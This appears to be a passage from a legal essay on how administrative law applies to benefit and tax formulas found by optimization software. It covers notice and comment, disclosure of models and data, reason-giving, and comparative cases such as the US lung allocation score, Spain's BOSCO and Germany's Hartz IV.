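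When a formula updates itself, the question of whether the agency must consult the public arises each time the optimizer runs. Price indexation is the easiest case, because an agency that multiplies last year's benefit by a published price index has no choice to make. Hart-Curran and Kranz say public comment on such "ministerial" steps is unnecessary, and the court in *Rodway* took much the same view.

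It is less clear whether an agency must consult the public when it re-estimates one parameter. In the formula for the top tax rate, with a threshold parameter of 1.5 and no weight on top earners' losses, raising the estimate of how strongly people respond to tax from 0.25 to 0.30 lowers the best rate from 73% to 69%. If the original rule named the data, the statistical method and the date of the update, an outsider could repeat the calculation, and the agency could say that it was only applying the rule. The FCC recalculates its telephone charge every quarter on a similar basis. But if staff can choose a different sample or method each year, that choice could move the rate by several points. The dispute in *Allina* was also about a choice, in that case whom to count, rather than about the arithmetic.

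A full re-optimization can change who gains and who loses. Suppose a benefit has a maximum of $1,000 a month, and the first run sets a work allowance of $520 and a withdrawal rate of 58%. A year later the optimizer runs on new data, with the same objective function and constraints, and returns an allowance of $300 and a rate of 45%:

| Monthly earnings | Award after the first run | Award after the second run | Change |
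|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $1,000.00 | $955.00 | −$45.00 |
| $1,200 | $605.60 | $595.00 | −$10.60 |
| $2,000 | $141.60 | $235.00 | +$93.40 |

Money has moved from people with low earnings to people with higher ones. If the two numbers appear in the regulation, replacing them amends it, and an agency must normally use the same procedure to change a rule as to make it.

The agency would have a stronger case if its regulation described only the search, because it could argue that the public has already commented on the method and that each run merely applies it. The telephone charge gives this argument some support, but a commenter can predict how that charge will respond to higher costs or lower revenue. Few people could have predicted the switch from 58% to 45%, so the public had no real chance to object to it. Someone may also have to choose between runs that score almost equally well, which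 is a new decision. No court appears to have ruled on a benefit formula of this kind.

Good cause would be hard to show for a run scheduled every January, because courts treat the exception as "essentially an emergency procedure". A direct final rule would avoid the delay if nobody objected, as happened with all 12 in GAO's sample. But an adverse comment would force the agency to withdraw the rule, and a change to a benefit with millions of recipients would almost certainly attract one. A safer design would let changes of up to, say, one percentage point in the rate take effect automatically and send larger ones through notice and comment.

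Where the benefits exemption still applies and no other statute overrides it, a federal agency does not have to consult the public about the first formula or later changes to it.

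## What must be disclosed, and how comments can change an optimized formula

An agency that consults the public has to decide how much of the search to publish. Read literally, the Administrative Procedure Act would let it announce only the terms of the proposal, such as a work allowance of $520 and a withdrawal rate of 58%. People could then say whether they liked the numbers, but not point out that the optimizer had used old rent figures or that another measure of poverty would have led to a withdrawal rate of 50%.

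### Data "known only to the agency"

Federal courts have asked for more disclosure since *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The Environmental Protection Agency had based pollution limits for new cement plants partly on tests it did not fully disclose until it was too late to comment on them. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal rules, held that an agency should not make rules from data that is, to a critical degree, "known only to the agency".

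The same court, the D.C. Circuit, extended this principle to a model in the *Owner-Operator* case (2007). A federal agency had raised the number of hours truck drivers may drive and work, and justified the increase with a model of crash risk. The court found that the agency had given nobody a chance to comment on the model's method and had not explained critical parts of it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, won this point, while the court rejected the arguments of the drivers' association for which the case is named.

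In the D.C. Circuit's *Am. Radio Relay League, Inc. v. FCC* (2008), amateur radio operators feared that internet service carried over power lines would interfere with their signals. The FCC thought this unlikely, partly because of its own field tests. It refused most of the operators' requests for its studies and later released some with passages blacked out. The court held that the FCC could not rely on a study and hide parts of it from commenters. It also held that the FCC had failed to justify its "extrapolation factor", which converts interference measured at one distance into an estimate for another. An optimizer can contain dozens of such numbers, and any of them might determine the result.

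In a separate opinion in *American Radio Relay League, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, accepted that precedent required the FCC to disclose the studies. But he wrote that the *Portland Cement* doctrine "cannot be squared with the text" of the Act. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court had told judges not to invent procedures that the Act does not contain.

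His objection is serious because the Act does not expressly require agencies to publish data or models. The best answer is that the Act entitles people to submit data and arguments, and they cannot challenge a calculation they have not seen. The D.C. Circuit must follow its precedents unless it or the Supreme Court overturns them, so an agency that withheld its optimizer would be taking a large risk.

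### A disclosure list for an optimizer

None of these cases involved an optimizer, but they suggest what an agency should publish about one:

| What the agency publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Objective function, with all its weights | See whose gains count most, and argue for a different goal |
| Data | Find outdated figures or missing groups of people |
| Simulator | Test whether its households work, spend and avoid tax as real ones do |
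| Constraints | Find the limit that drives the result, and argue for relaxing it |
| Code | Rerun the search and look for programming errors |
| Rejected candidates | See whether a simpler or more generous formula scored almost as well |
| Sensitivity tests | Learn which assumptions would change the answer if they were wrong |

The legal support for requiring disclosure is strongest for the data and the simulator, which closely resemble the cement tests and the crash-risk model. *Owner-Operator* should also cover the objective function and the constraints, because nobody can follow an optimizer's method without them. It is less certain that an agency must disclose its code, because a court might accept a complete written description instead.

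An agency could also argue that it did not rely on the candidates it rejected. That argument is weak if the agency defends its formula as the one that scored best, because that defense depends on how the others scored. In its report on the Thrifty Food Plan, USDA left out the price cut-offs it had rejected.

### When a good comment changes the answer

Agencies may change a proposal after reading the comments. But the final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that the people it affects could reasonably have anticipated it. If they could not, the agency must invite comments again.

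The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied this test in 2010 to the FCC's auctions of radio frequencies. Small companies got a discount on their bids and had to repay some of it if they later lost their small-company status. The FCC extended the repayment period from five years to ten, and the court struck down the extension because the FCC had not warned anyone that it might make that change.

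An optimizer makes surprises of this kind more likely. Suppose an agency wants as few children in poverty as possible, and two schedules score almost the same. It proposes schedule A. A commenter then shows that the data understated childcare costs, and the agency corrects the figures and runs the search again:

| Schedule | Work allowance | Withdrawal rate | Children in poverty, first run | Children in poverty, corrected data |
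|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $650 | 65% | 100,400 | 103,000 |
| B | $200 | 42% | 100,900 | 102,600 |

The correction raised both totals by less than 3%, but B now has the better score. A parent who earns $650 a month would keep her whole benefit under A but lose $189 of it under B. She had no reason to comment on the proposal because it did not hurt her. The agency was right under the law to take a good comment into account, but it may now have to start the rulemaking again.

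The agency could avoid this by proposing the method together with a range of results. In the notice, it would set out both schedules, explain which corrections would favor each, and invite comments on both. The range has to be narrow enough to be informative, since a range of 0% to 100% would be useless. The agency could also require the final rate to stay within, say, five percentage points of the proposed one, though this may rule out the best-scoring schedule. If the rerun produces a result outside the range, a second, shorter comment period is the safest course.

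An agency can also consult in stages, first on the goal and the data and then on the result. The US transplant system did this when it redesigned how it allocates donated lungs.

### The lung allocation score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules for allocating donated organs. It consults under its own federal regulation, not the Administrative Procedure Act, but it had the same problem of explaining a search to non-programmers.

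The US organ transplant network's old rules sorted lung patients into 36 categories, largely by distance from the donor. A patient 251 nautical miles away could rank below a much less urgent one at 249. Since March 2023, each patient has instead had a score out of 100, the sum of nine ratings each multiplied by a weight. Urgency has a weight of 25%, so a patient whose urgency rates 75.608 out of 100 gets 18.902 points for it.

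The network began in 2020 by having 196 patients, professionals and members of the public compare the factors in pairs, to learn what they valued. Their answers put about 10% of the weight on efficiency, which mainly means keeping journeys short. By one statistical estimate, the old rules had put 81% of the weight on distance.

Researchers at MIT then applied optimization and machine learning to data from a simulator of lung allocation. They gave the committee in charge curves rather than a single best answer. The curves showed how much of one goal the committee would have to give up to gain more of another. Lowering the weight on distance prevented many deaths at first, but once the weight was low, lowering it further mostly lengthened journeys. A weight above 10% for blood type risked overcorrecting and leaving patients with types A and AB worse off than those with types O and B. Raising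 the weight for children above 20% made little further difference to their chances. The analysis used patients from 2009 to 2011 and left out two of the nine factors because the simulator had no data for them.

The committee used the curves to choose six options for a second round of official simulations. Miller (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, published the results with the proposal:

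| Option | Deaths on the waiting list | Deaths within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 23.38% | 195 |
| Urgency and outcomes equal, efficiency 10% | 260 | 23.44% | 353 |
| Urgency and outcomes equal, efficiency 15% | 269 | 23.64% | 283 |
| Urgency and outcomes equal, efficiency 20% | 280 | 24.08% | 236 |
| Urgency counts about double, efficiency 10% | 231 | 23.71% | 345 |
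| Urgency counts about double, efficiency 15% | 236 | 24.07% | 288 |
| Urgency counts about double, efficiency 20% | 247 | 23.86% | 245 |

"Outcomes" here means expected survival after a transplant. The public could also experiment with an online dashboard. According to slides from the Organ Donation Alliance (2021), users could change the weights, see how the order of a sample list of patients changed, and compare two patients directly.

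The committee proposed equal weights with 10% for efficiency because it said this gave the best combined survival before and after transplant. The table appears to conflict with that claim. Doubling the weight on urgency led to 29 fewer deaths on the waiting list, while the death rate after transplant rose by only 0.27 percentage points. It would take more than 10,700 transplants for the additional deaths to offset the 29 avoided, and US hospitals were performing roughly 2,500 a year. The committee's chart may have measured survival differently, but an outsider could raise the question only because the network had published the options it rejected.

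### What the comments changed

The comment period ran for about two months from 3 August 2021. Some commenters wanted urgency to keep its double weight, because doctors can predict deaths on the waiting list better than deaths after a transplant. Others wanted to judge outcomes after one year instead of five, to give past organ donors more points, or to phase out children's extra points after they turn 18.

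The committee discussed these requests in October, and its minutes (OPTN, 2021) record the arguments on both sides. One member said that the forecast of survival after transplant was no better than flipping a coin, which was slightly exaggerated. Given one patient who survived and one who died, the five-year model would correctly identify the survivor 59.3% of the time, and the one-year model 60.6%. The committee kept the five-year measure because the two were about equally reliable. It liked the idea of phasing out children's points but thought it would need data to justify any particular age.

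In the end it kept all nine weights. It stopped hospitals from requesting exceptions based on efficiency and enlarged the exception review board from nine members to 12. The final paper, also titled *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn 2021), provided for monitoring reports after three months, after six months and then yearly for three years. The network's board approved the plan on 6 December.

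The public had more influence a year earlier, before there was a proposal. The 2020 exercise suggested the 10% weight for efficiency, the 20% weight for children, and the equal weights for urgency and outcomes. Participants' complaints that one year was too short also helped persuade the committee to adopt the five-year measure. Participants favored about 12% for past donors, but past donors got 5%. Comments are least likely to change a formula when an agency asks for them only after the optimizer has finished.

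Miller and Alcorn also used the MIT analysis as a legal defense. Federal regulations forbid ranking patients by where they live or are listed, except to the extent that other goals, such as efficient placement, require it. The curves helped show why distance should count for 10% of the score and not much more.

### Changing the weights first and consulting later

In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which oversees the network, reported that more organs were going to patients out of ranked order. The rise correlated with the 2023 lung policy, though this does not prove the policy caused it. The next month the network's board voted to raise the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and shrink the others in proportion. Urgency and outcomes fell from 25% each to 23.6%, and children's points from 20% to 18.9%. In its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*,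 HRSA expects shorter journeys and better compliance but acknowledges that the change will not completely stop out-of-order allocation.

The board used an emergency procedure, so the new weights took effect in May 2026 and the public could comment only afterwards, until 3 July. The network's lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. In *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, complains that the board did little modelling in advance, and that this modelling suggested more deaths among patients who are hard to match.

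The 2021 table roughly shows the trade-off. With urgency and outcomes weighted equally, raising the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% cut the median distance from 353 to 283 nautical miles and added nine deaths on the waiting list. The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 change also cut the points for children and for biological disadvantages and introduced a new distance scale. But five years after the original consultation, critics had a published estimate to start from.

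### Trade secrets and purchasing terms

An agency may be unable to disclose its model because it lacks the right to. James Goodwin and Arvind Salem explain how this happens in *FAR from the APA* (2026), a post on the law blog Notice & Comment. US agencies buy most AI under Part 12 of the federal purchasing rules, which covers commercial products. Part 12 favors speed and gives the government roughly the terms any other customer would get. Companies do not normally show customers a model's training data or internal weights, so the agency has no right to see them either, although it can ask.

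Their example is SweetREX, an AI tool built mainly on Google's Gemini. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations, and staff who disagreed with its recommendations had to justify themselves in writing. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to buy such tools under Part 15 instead, which is slower but lets agencies negotiate rights to inspect and audit a model. In March 2026, the government's purchasing agency proposed a contract clause that would have bound AI suppliers directly, but the industry objected that the clause threatened its intellectual property.

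If an agency publishes its objective function, constraints and data, anyone can solve the same problem with different software and compare the answers, so it hardly matters that the original program is secret. For many optimizers, Goodwin and Salem therefore go too far in concluding that agencies generally cannot buy an AI model for rulemaking under Part 12 and also comply with the Administrative Procedure Act. Purchasing terms matter much more when a company supplies the simulator, or a language model that simulates taxpayers, because the company's hidden assumptions then help determine the formula. An agency that cannot disclose those assumptions should not rely on them.

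### AERIUS and BOSCO

European courts have dealt with secret government software more directly. Dutch authorities used a program called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen farms and other projects would deposit on protected nature areas, and relied on its results when issuing permits. Opponents of the permits could not properly check the calculations. In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest general administrative court in the Netherlands, ruled that the government had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the program. It had to do so fully, in good time and without waiting for a request, so that people could challenge the decisions on equal terms. The Dutch Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2018 to automated property valuations used for tax.

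Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025 and ordered the release of the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. The government introduced the discount in 2009 for an estimated five million households, according to the FSFE (2026), a free-software organization. Civio, a Spanish transparency group, first asked for the code in 2018 and lost repeatedly before reaching the Supreme Court (Civio, 2025).

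The government argued that disclosing the code would endanger security and infringe its intellectual property. The Tribunal Supremo weighed these interests against the public's right to information and ruled for Civio in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). It reasoned that when software helps decide people's social rights, they may need the code to check that the program follows the law.

The two rulings complement each other. BOSCO applies eligibility rules that already exist in legislation, so people can check its code for departures from them. But they could not learn from the code for an optimized formula why the withdrawal rate is 58%. For that, they would need the kind of choices and assumptions that the Dutch court ordered the government to publish.

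### The case for secrecy

People might game a formula they understand. The lung committee discussed an example. Patients who join the list before they turn 18 keep their extra points afterwards, so a hospital could register a teenager early and mark her as inactive to save the points for later. One member replied that fewer than 20 children were on the list and the risk was small. The committee kept the rule and chose to watch for abuse.

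Keeping benefit and tax formulas secret would be a poor way to prevent gaming. People need to know the rates to plan their lives, and the formulas are usually optimized on the assumption that people will respond to the rates. The argument for secrecy is stronger for software that picks tax returns to audit or flags suspicious claims, since cheats who knew the triggers could avoid them.

Publishing an optimizer also lets well-funded groups game the consultation. A company could rerun the search hundreds of times, find the data correction that benefits it most, and submit only that one. Claimants' groups can rarely afford to do the same, but a free public tool like the lung dashboard would reduce that disadvantage.

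Security is a good reason to protect some code, because attackers could look for weaknesses in a payment system. A program that searches for a formula once, on an agency's own computers, gives them much less to exploit, so the agency could publish the search code and restrict access to the payment system.

The data is harder to release because a realistic simulator may contain the tax and benefit records of real families, who could be identifiable even without their names. The agency could publish summary figures and artificial records with similar patterns, and let approved outside researchers rerun the search on the real data in a secure facility.

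## Giving reasons for a formula found by search

An outsider who has an agency's data and code can confirm that a withdrawal rate of 58% scored better than one of 55%, but this doesn't show that 58% is a good rate. A court will ask the agency why it chose the rate, and having the best score is an adequate reason only if the agency can also defend its scoring method.

### Reasons that count in a US court

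The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1981 the federal traffic safety agency dropped a rule that required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It said manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal, mainly because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court looks for a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency normally fails this test if it ignores an important aspect of the problem or relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.

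An agency could repeat the car safety agency's mistake by searching too narrowly. If its optimizer tested only rates between 50% and 70%, and commenters had asked about 45%, the agency could not answer them by citing a high score for 58%.

The reasons must also be the agency's own, and it must give them when it acts. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the financial regulator had stopped a company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganization, citing old court decisions. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order, and refused to uphold it on grounds the regulator had not given. The regulator then reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. An agency that chose a 58% rate to reduce child poverty could not defend it in court as the rate that best encourages work. It would have to adopt the rate again for that reason.

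In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent a decision back to the agency because it found the agency's explanation contrived. The Secretary of Commerce wanted to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that he had made up his mind much earlier and that his staff had looked for a department to request the question.

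Officials can easily use an optimizer to produce contrived reasons. If they already want 58%, they can try different objective functions until the search returns it, then publish only the function that worked. The arithmetic would be correct, and anyone who reran the published search would also get 58%. Only a log of all the runs would reveal what the officials had done, much as an internal memo revealed USDA's unpublished reasons for its food waste allowance.

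An agency must still give reasons for a rule that falls under the benefits exemption, and a court can strike down an unexplained benefit rule as arbitrary. In August 2026 a federal judge in Rhode Island threw out new conditions on housing grants because the government had not sufficiently explained why they were needed, according to Law360's *HUD Grant Conditions Void For Failing APA, Judge Rules*.

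### Four questions about one rate

A rate of 58% found by an optimizer depends on several choices, and the agency should be able to answer a question about each:

- Why this objective? The agency might have counted the children below the poverty line, or added up how far below it their families are. The score cannot justify this choice, because it already assumes one of the two. The reason has to come from the statute or from a policy judgment that officials will defend openly.
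- Why this model of behavior? The simulator may assume that parents work a little less when the withdrawal rate rises. Evidence can support that assumption, though rarely a precise figure.
- Why these constraints? Many optimizers can report how much the score would improve if officials loosened a limit slightly, which economists call the limit's shadow price. If raising the cap on any household's loss from $20 to $21 a month would lift another 300 children out of poverty, officials need a good reason for stopping at $20.
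- Why this answer, when another schedule scored almost the same?

Officials can write down their reasons for the objective, the model and the constraints before the search begins, but they can explain a choice between formulas with similar scores only after seeing the results. An agency that automatically adopts the highest-scoring formula may not notice that it has made such a choice.

### Two schedules that score 100.0 and 99.9

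Suppose a state must save $3 million a month on a family benefit. Its optimizer looks for the cut that does the least harm to welfare, and scores each schedule against the best one found:

| Schedule | Who loses | Loss per family each month | Families affected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Couples with three or more children | $60 | 50,000 | 100.0 |
| B | Single parents with one child | $30 | 100,000 | 99.9 |

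Both schedules save the full $3 million. The scores come from a simulator that uses a sample of households, so the state draws ten new samples and scores both schedules on each. A scores higher on six samples and B on four. If each schedule were equally likely to score higher on any sample, A would still score higher on six or more of the ten about 38% of the time, so the test is hardly evidence that A is better.

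If the state drew a thousand samples, it might find that A really does lead by 0.1 in the simulator, but the simulator would be no more accurate about real families. It rests on guesses about how much parents will work and what an extra dollar is worth to them, and a small change in either guess could move the scores by several points.

The state therefore cannot use the score to justify taking $60 from each of the larger families and nothing from the single parents. It could favor B because larger families may already be poorer and a loss of $30 is easier to absorb than one of $60, or favor A because B hurts twice as many households. A court would probably accept either schedule if the state admitted that the scores were too close to separate them and explained its preference. If officials picked A because they disapproved of large families, but wrote that they picked it for its score, they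 would be giving a pretext, as the Secretary of Commerce did.

It would be safer for the optimizer to return every schedule within its margin of error and for officials to choose among them in writing. Jones and Ünel give similar advice about AI systems that propose regulatory standards in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* They think an agency is on firmer legal ground if it picks one of three proposals after seeing the advantages and disadvantages of each than if it adopts a single proposal without further explanation.

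### Is it enough to describe the search?

Coglianese and Lehr argue that agencies can use machine learning without violating US delegation law and still meet their duty to give reasons. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, sets out their argument on reasons. Courts have never insisted on knowing what officials were thinking, and they defer most on technical questions. It should therefore be enough for an agency to state the model's goal, describe its data and design, and publish tests of its accuracy, even if nobody can explain how the model reached a particular result. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese 2021) suggests that using such models responsibly might even make agencies more expert and more democratically accountable than they are today.

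The best reply in *Machine Rulemaking* is that a carefully designed model can still produce irrational results. Amazon spent four years on a program to pick out promising job applicants. The program learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", and the company abandoned it because nobody could guarantee that it would not find other ways to discriminate. The note also gives a hypothetical example in which a statute requires an agency to consider three factors. If the agency trains a model on all three, the model might place 99.99% of its weight on two of them without anyone being able to tell.

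This cannot happen unnoticed with a published formula, since anyone can see which facts count and how much. Even according to the note, a rule raises no new problem when the agency can understand and confirm the pattern that a model found. Coglianese and Lehr are therefore mostly right about published formulas. A good account of the goal, the data and the tests would explain the objective, the model of behavior and, with a little more detail, the constraints. It would not explain why the state chose schedule A over schedule B, because the same search produced both.

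The argument is weaker for opaque models, where the 99.99% problem is real, and weaker still for self-updating formulas. Under *Chenery*, a court looks at the reasons the agency gave when it adopted the rule. If the optimizer has since changed the rate from 58% to 45%, the agency gave those reasons before the current rate existed.

### Reasons as a discipline on officials

Most of the debate about opaque models concerns what to tell the people they affect. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg (2019) argues that explanation is just as important for the people who write the rules. Having to explain their reasoning helps them find gaps in it, especially if they expect critics to read the explanation.

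Strandburg thinks the law requires officials to give reasons because nobody can see into their heads, and because people are prone to bias and error. The requirement can serve its purpose even if their explanations don't accurately describe how they thought. Strandburg therefore rejects a common defense of opaque models, that human minds are black boxes too.

Strandburg also points out that designers can explain most of a model: what it predicts, which facts it uses, where the data came from and how well it did in tests. Only the path from a person's facts to the result stays hidden. That is a real loss, because someone who can read a rule can imagine an unusual case and see that the rule would get it wrong.

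Her example is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were in danger. Patients with asthma looked low-risk in the data because hospitals had routinely sent them to intensive care, where they did well. The researchers noticed this only because they had also built a simpler model that they could read. The more accurate, opaque model learned from the same data and presumably contained the same mistake. A benefit optimizer could go wrong in a similar way if its data showed disabled people spending little on travel because they could not afford a suitable taxi.

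Strandburg would let agencies use opaque models but require them to explain as much as they can about those models. She worries that if courts insisted on a full explanation, agencies would argue that their models are not rules and that the duty to explain therefore does not apply.

One objection is that agencies write their explanations for judges and learn little from writing them. Jones and Ünel describe agencies that more or less finish a rule before they take comments, then use the final text to protect it from lawsuits. An explanation written that late cannot improve the search, which is already over. USDA's experience with the Thrifty Food Plan partly supports this objection, since the team knew it would have to publish a report and still kept poor records. This is a good argument for making officials write their reasons earlier, which Strandburg would presumably welcome.

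### What a claimant is owed

Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State* (2024) that when the state gives a person reasons, it treats her as someone who can understand and judge what it does to her. For that she needs the reasons for the decision in her own case, and even a careful description of the model's design is not enough. They imagine an official who denies a benefits claim and, instead of saying why, explains who appointed her, under what law, and how she guards against bias. All of this may be true and useful, but the claimant still does not know why her claim was denied.

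One reply to the point about human minds is that a full account of an official's brain chemistry would explain what caused her decision without justifying it. Courts want the reasons she thought supported the decision, and people can usually state those.

A harder objection is that a model's proven accuracy is itself a reason to follow it. US law accepts such indirect reasons in some cases. Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, American law professors, argue that an agency acts rationally if it just picks an option when the facts cannot show which is best. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that an opaque model is different because its prediction is supposed to follow from the facts, so there should be a direct reason for it, which the agency cannot give. On this view, choosing between A and B is easier to defend than using an opaque model, because the score cannot settle that choice.

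Sarid and Ben-Zvi accept that an opaque model's speed and accuracy can outweigh the loss of reasons, and they do not want to ban such models. They think the loss is easier to justify where a statute expressly authorizes the model.

Sarid and Ben-Zvi's argument has less force against a published formula, and they themselves exclude algorithms whose results people can check independently. When ministers cut the Universal Credit withdrawal rate from 63% to 55%, nobody owed each claimant a personal explanation, and claimants could still work out their awards from the regulations.

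They also have a longer-term worry, which does apply to some published formulas. The sociologist Max Weber used the term disenchantment for the way modern people came to see the world as something they could understand. Sarid and Ben-Zvi fear that opaque models will reverse this, so that people live under a state they find mysterious. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a 2026 paper, finds the same general concern in the early history of US railroad regulation, when the government began to rely on economists and statistics that elected bodies could not easily follow. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, adds that AI often relies on correlations that make no intuitive sense, while people expect to see how a regulation serves its purpose. A formula with one withdrawal rate would raise little concern of this kind, but a tax schedule like the AI Economist's,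 with its highest rates on middle incomes for no reason its designers could give, would raise much more.

### When AI also writes the reasons

US agencies have recently used language models to draft and repeal rules. This creates a problem that ordinary optimizers do not, because the same model can write both the rule and the reasons for it.

SweetREX, the tool that Musk's team used on housing regulations, looks for sections that no statute requires, according to Wired's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) cites government documents showing that the tool also targeted rules that impose costs on private companies or limit innovation. SweetREX could process more than 100,000 public comments in under half an hour. A July 2025 slide deck listed on the blog Notice & Comment proposed using the team's AI to target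 half of all federal regulations.

Other agencies have similar plans. The Treasury has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Transportation Department wants to use Google's Gemini to draft new rules. *Government by AI?* (Coburn, 2026) quotes the department's top lawyer as saying that it doesn't need "the perfect rule" and wants "good enough."

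*State Farm* was about a repeal, so an agency needs reasons to remove a rule as well as to make one. The agency cannot justify a repeal just by showing that no statute requires the rule. Congress often allows a rule without requiring it, and the agency presumably had reasons for adopting it, so it must explain why it has changed its mind. An agency that considers only a rule's cost to companies also leaves out the rule's benefits, which are likely to be an important aspect of the problem. The housing staff had to justify disagreeing with SweetREX, so they wrote reasons for keeping rules, but in court the agency would need reasons for repealing the others.

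The Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence* points out that when a user asks an AI model to explain a result, the answer may not be the model's actual basis for it. It compares this to the law on contrived reasons. Jones and Ünel are less alarmed. They note that the Administrative Procedure Act does not forbid computational tools, and they expect courts to judge the final rule on its evidence, the alternatives the agency considered and the agency's answers to comments. A judge would probably ask how the agency used AI only if something else looked suspicious.

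Jones and Ünel are probably right about what courts will do, but the comparison with the census case is imperfect. That case depended on the Secretary of Commerce's actual motives, and a language model is not the official making the decision. The legal question is whether the responsible official considered the reasons and adopted them as her own. If she signed a machine-written explanation without reading it, the agency would be offering apparent reasons that nobody had weighed.

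Commenters can ask an agency how it used AI in writing a rule. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes a comment that asked a federal agency which AI product it had used, what prompts staff had entered, what output they had received and how they had checked it. Ascher concedes that the duty to explain a computer model may not cover every use of AI in drafting, but an agency would probably have to give a reasoned response to the request.

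### The German subsistence minimum

In a February 2010 ruling, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined, almost line by line, the calculation behind Hartz IV, the basic benefit for people out of work. When the benefit began in 2005, a single adult in western Germany received €345 a month and a child under 14 received 60% of that, or €207. The government had started from a survey of what the poorest fifth of single-person households spent, then deducted items it thought unnecessary.

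The court held that the constitution guarantees everyone the means for a dignified existence. It required parliament to calculate the amount openly, from reliable figures and by a method it followed consistently. The court did not set an amount itself or find €345 obviously too low, but it held that the Hartz IV calculation did not meet these requirements. The calculation included deductions for furs, tailored clothes and gliders, though nobody had checked whether poor households bought any. It left out education altogether. The 60% rate for children was not based on any study of children's needs and left out costs such as schoolbooks and calculators.

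Parliament had until the end of 2010 to redo the calculation. As in *Rodway*, the claimants received better reasons but very little extra money. The new calculation raised the benefit for a single adult from €359 to €364.

Later rulings applied the same approach to assumptions about behavior. In 2019 the court allowed benefit cuts of 30% for people who failed to cooperate with the job center, but rejected cuts of 60% or more because the government lacked sound evidence that such harsh penalties were needed. In 2022 it struck down a 10% reduction for single asylum seekers in shared housing. The government had assumed that they saved money by shopping and cooking together, but could not show that they did. A simulator could easily contain the same assumption.

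The German court lets lawmakers give their reasons later than American courts let agencies give theirs. It held in 2012, and again in 2014 when it upheld the revised benefit, that parliament need not state its reasons when it passes the law, as long as a sound calculation can justify the amount. Under *Chenery*, a US agency that produced its calculation only after being sued would normally lose.

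In Germany, the guarantee of a minimum belongs to each person. An optimized benefit schedule would therefore be unconstitutional if it pushed some families below that minimum, even if its average score were excellent. Parliament would have to make the minimum a constraint on the optimization.

### KM's care budget

In *R (KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012), the UK Supreme Court considered how a council should explain an amount produced partly by a formula. KM was a severely disabled man of 26, and the council had offered him £84,678 a year to pay for his care. It had scored his needs in points, converted the points into money, and then used a second calculator designed for people with very high needs. KM argued that he needed much more and that the council had not properly explained the figure.

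The court accepted the formula as a starting point. The council then had to cost the services he needed in reasonable detail, to check whether the formula's figure was about right. The explanation could be short. The court drew on *Savva*, a 2010 case in which the Court of Appeal suggested that a council could list the services, the hours and the assumed hourly cost. A council that offered someone £31,200 a year, for example, might say that this would buy 40 hours of care a week at £15 an hour.

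KM lost, although the court thought the council should have told him more about how £84,678 would meet his needs. By the time the court ruled, the evidence showed that the sum was reasonable, so sending the decision back would have been pointless. Here too, the court relied on an explanation that came later than *Chenery* would allow.

The council's list of services and prices gave KM a separate way to check the result, without explaining how the points system worked. Such a list would be just as useful if an opaque model had produced the figure. The method suits benefits that pay for particular things. Nutritionists can price a week's menus and compare the total with the food benefit, but no price list would show whether a withdrawal rate should be 55% or 58%.

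## How courts review a formula

Without a price list like the one in KM's case, a judge has to look at the formula itself, but does not rerun the agency's model. US courts leave most technical choices to the agency. *Loper Bright* ended deference to agencies on what a statute means, but not on data and statistics. Courts still strike down models, usually over a mismatch that a careful reader can spot without mathematics.

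### Medicare's threshold for costly patients

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for each type of illness, plus an "outlier" payment when a patient's care is unusually expensive. The outlier payment is 80% of the cost above a threshold, which the health department resets every year. The department simulates the coming year's bills and searches for a single unknown, the threshold at which outlier payments would make up between 5% and 6% of the total, as the statute requires. It aims for 5.1%, according to the D.C. Circuit (2017).

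In *District Hospital Partners, L.P. v. Burwell* (2015), Judge Karen Henderson gives an example of a Medicare outlier payment. Medicare's fixed rate for a broken bone is $3,000 and the hospital must absorb the next $10,000, so the threshold is $13,000. If the treatment costs $23,000, the outlier payment is 80% of the $10,000 above the threshold, or $8,000. But the department estimated costs by multiplying the hospital's bill by the ratio of costs to charges in an old report, so a hospital could gain by suddenly raising its prices. A 70% increase would raise the estimated cost of the same treatment to $39,100 and the outlier payment to $20,880.

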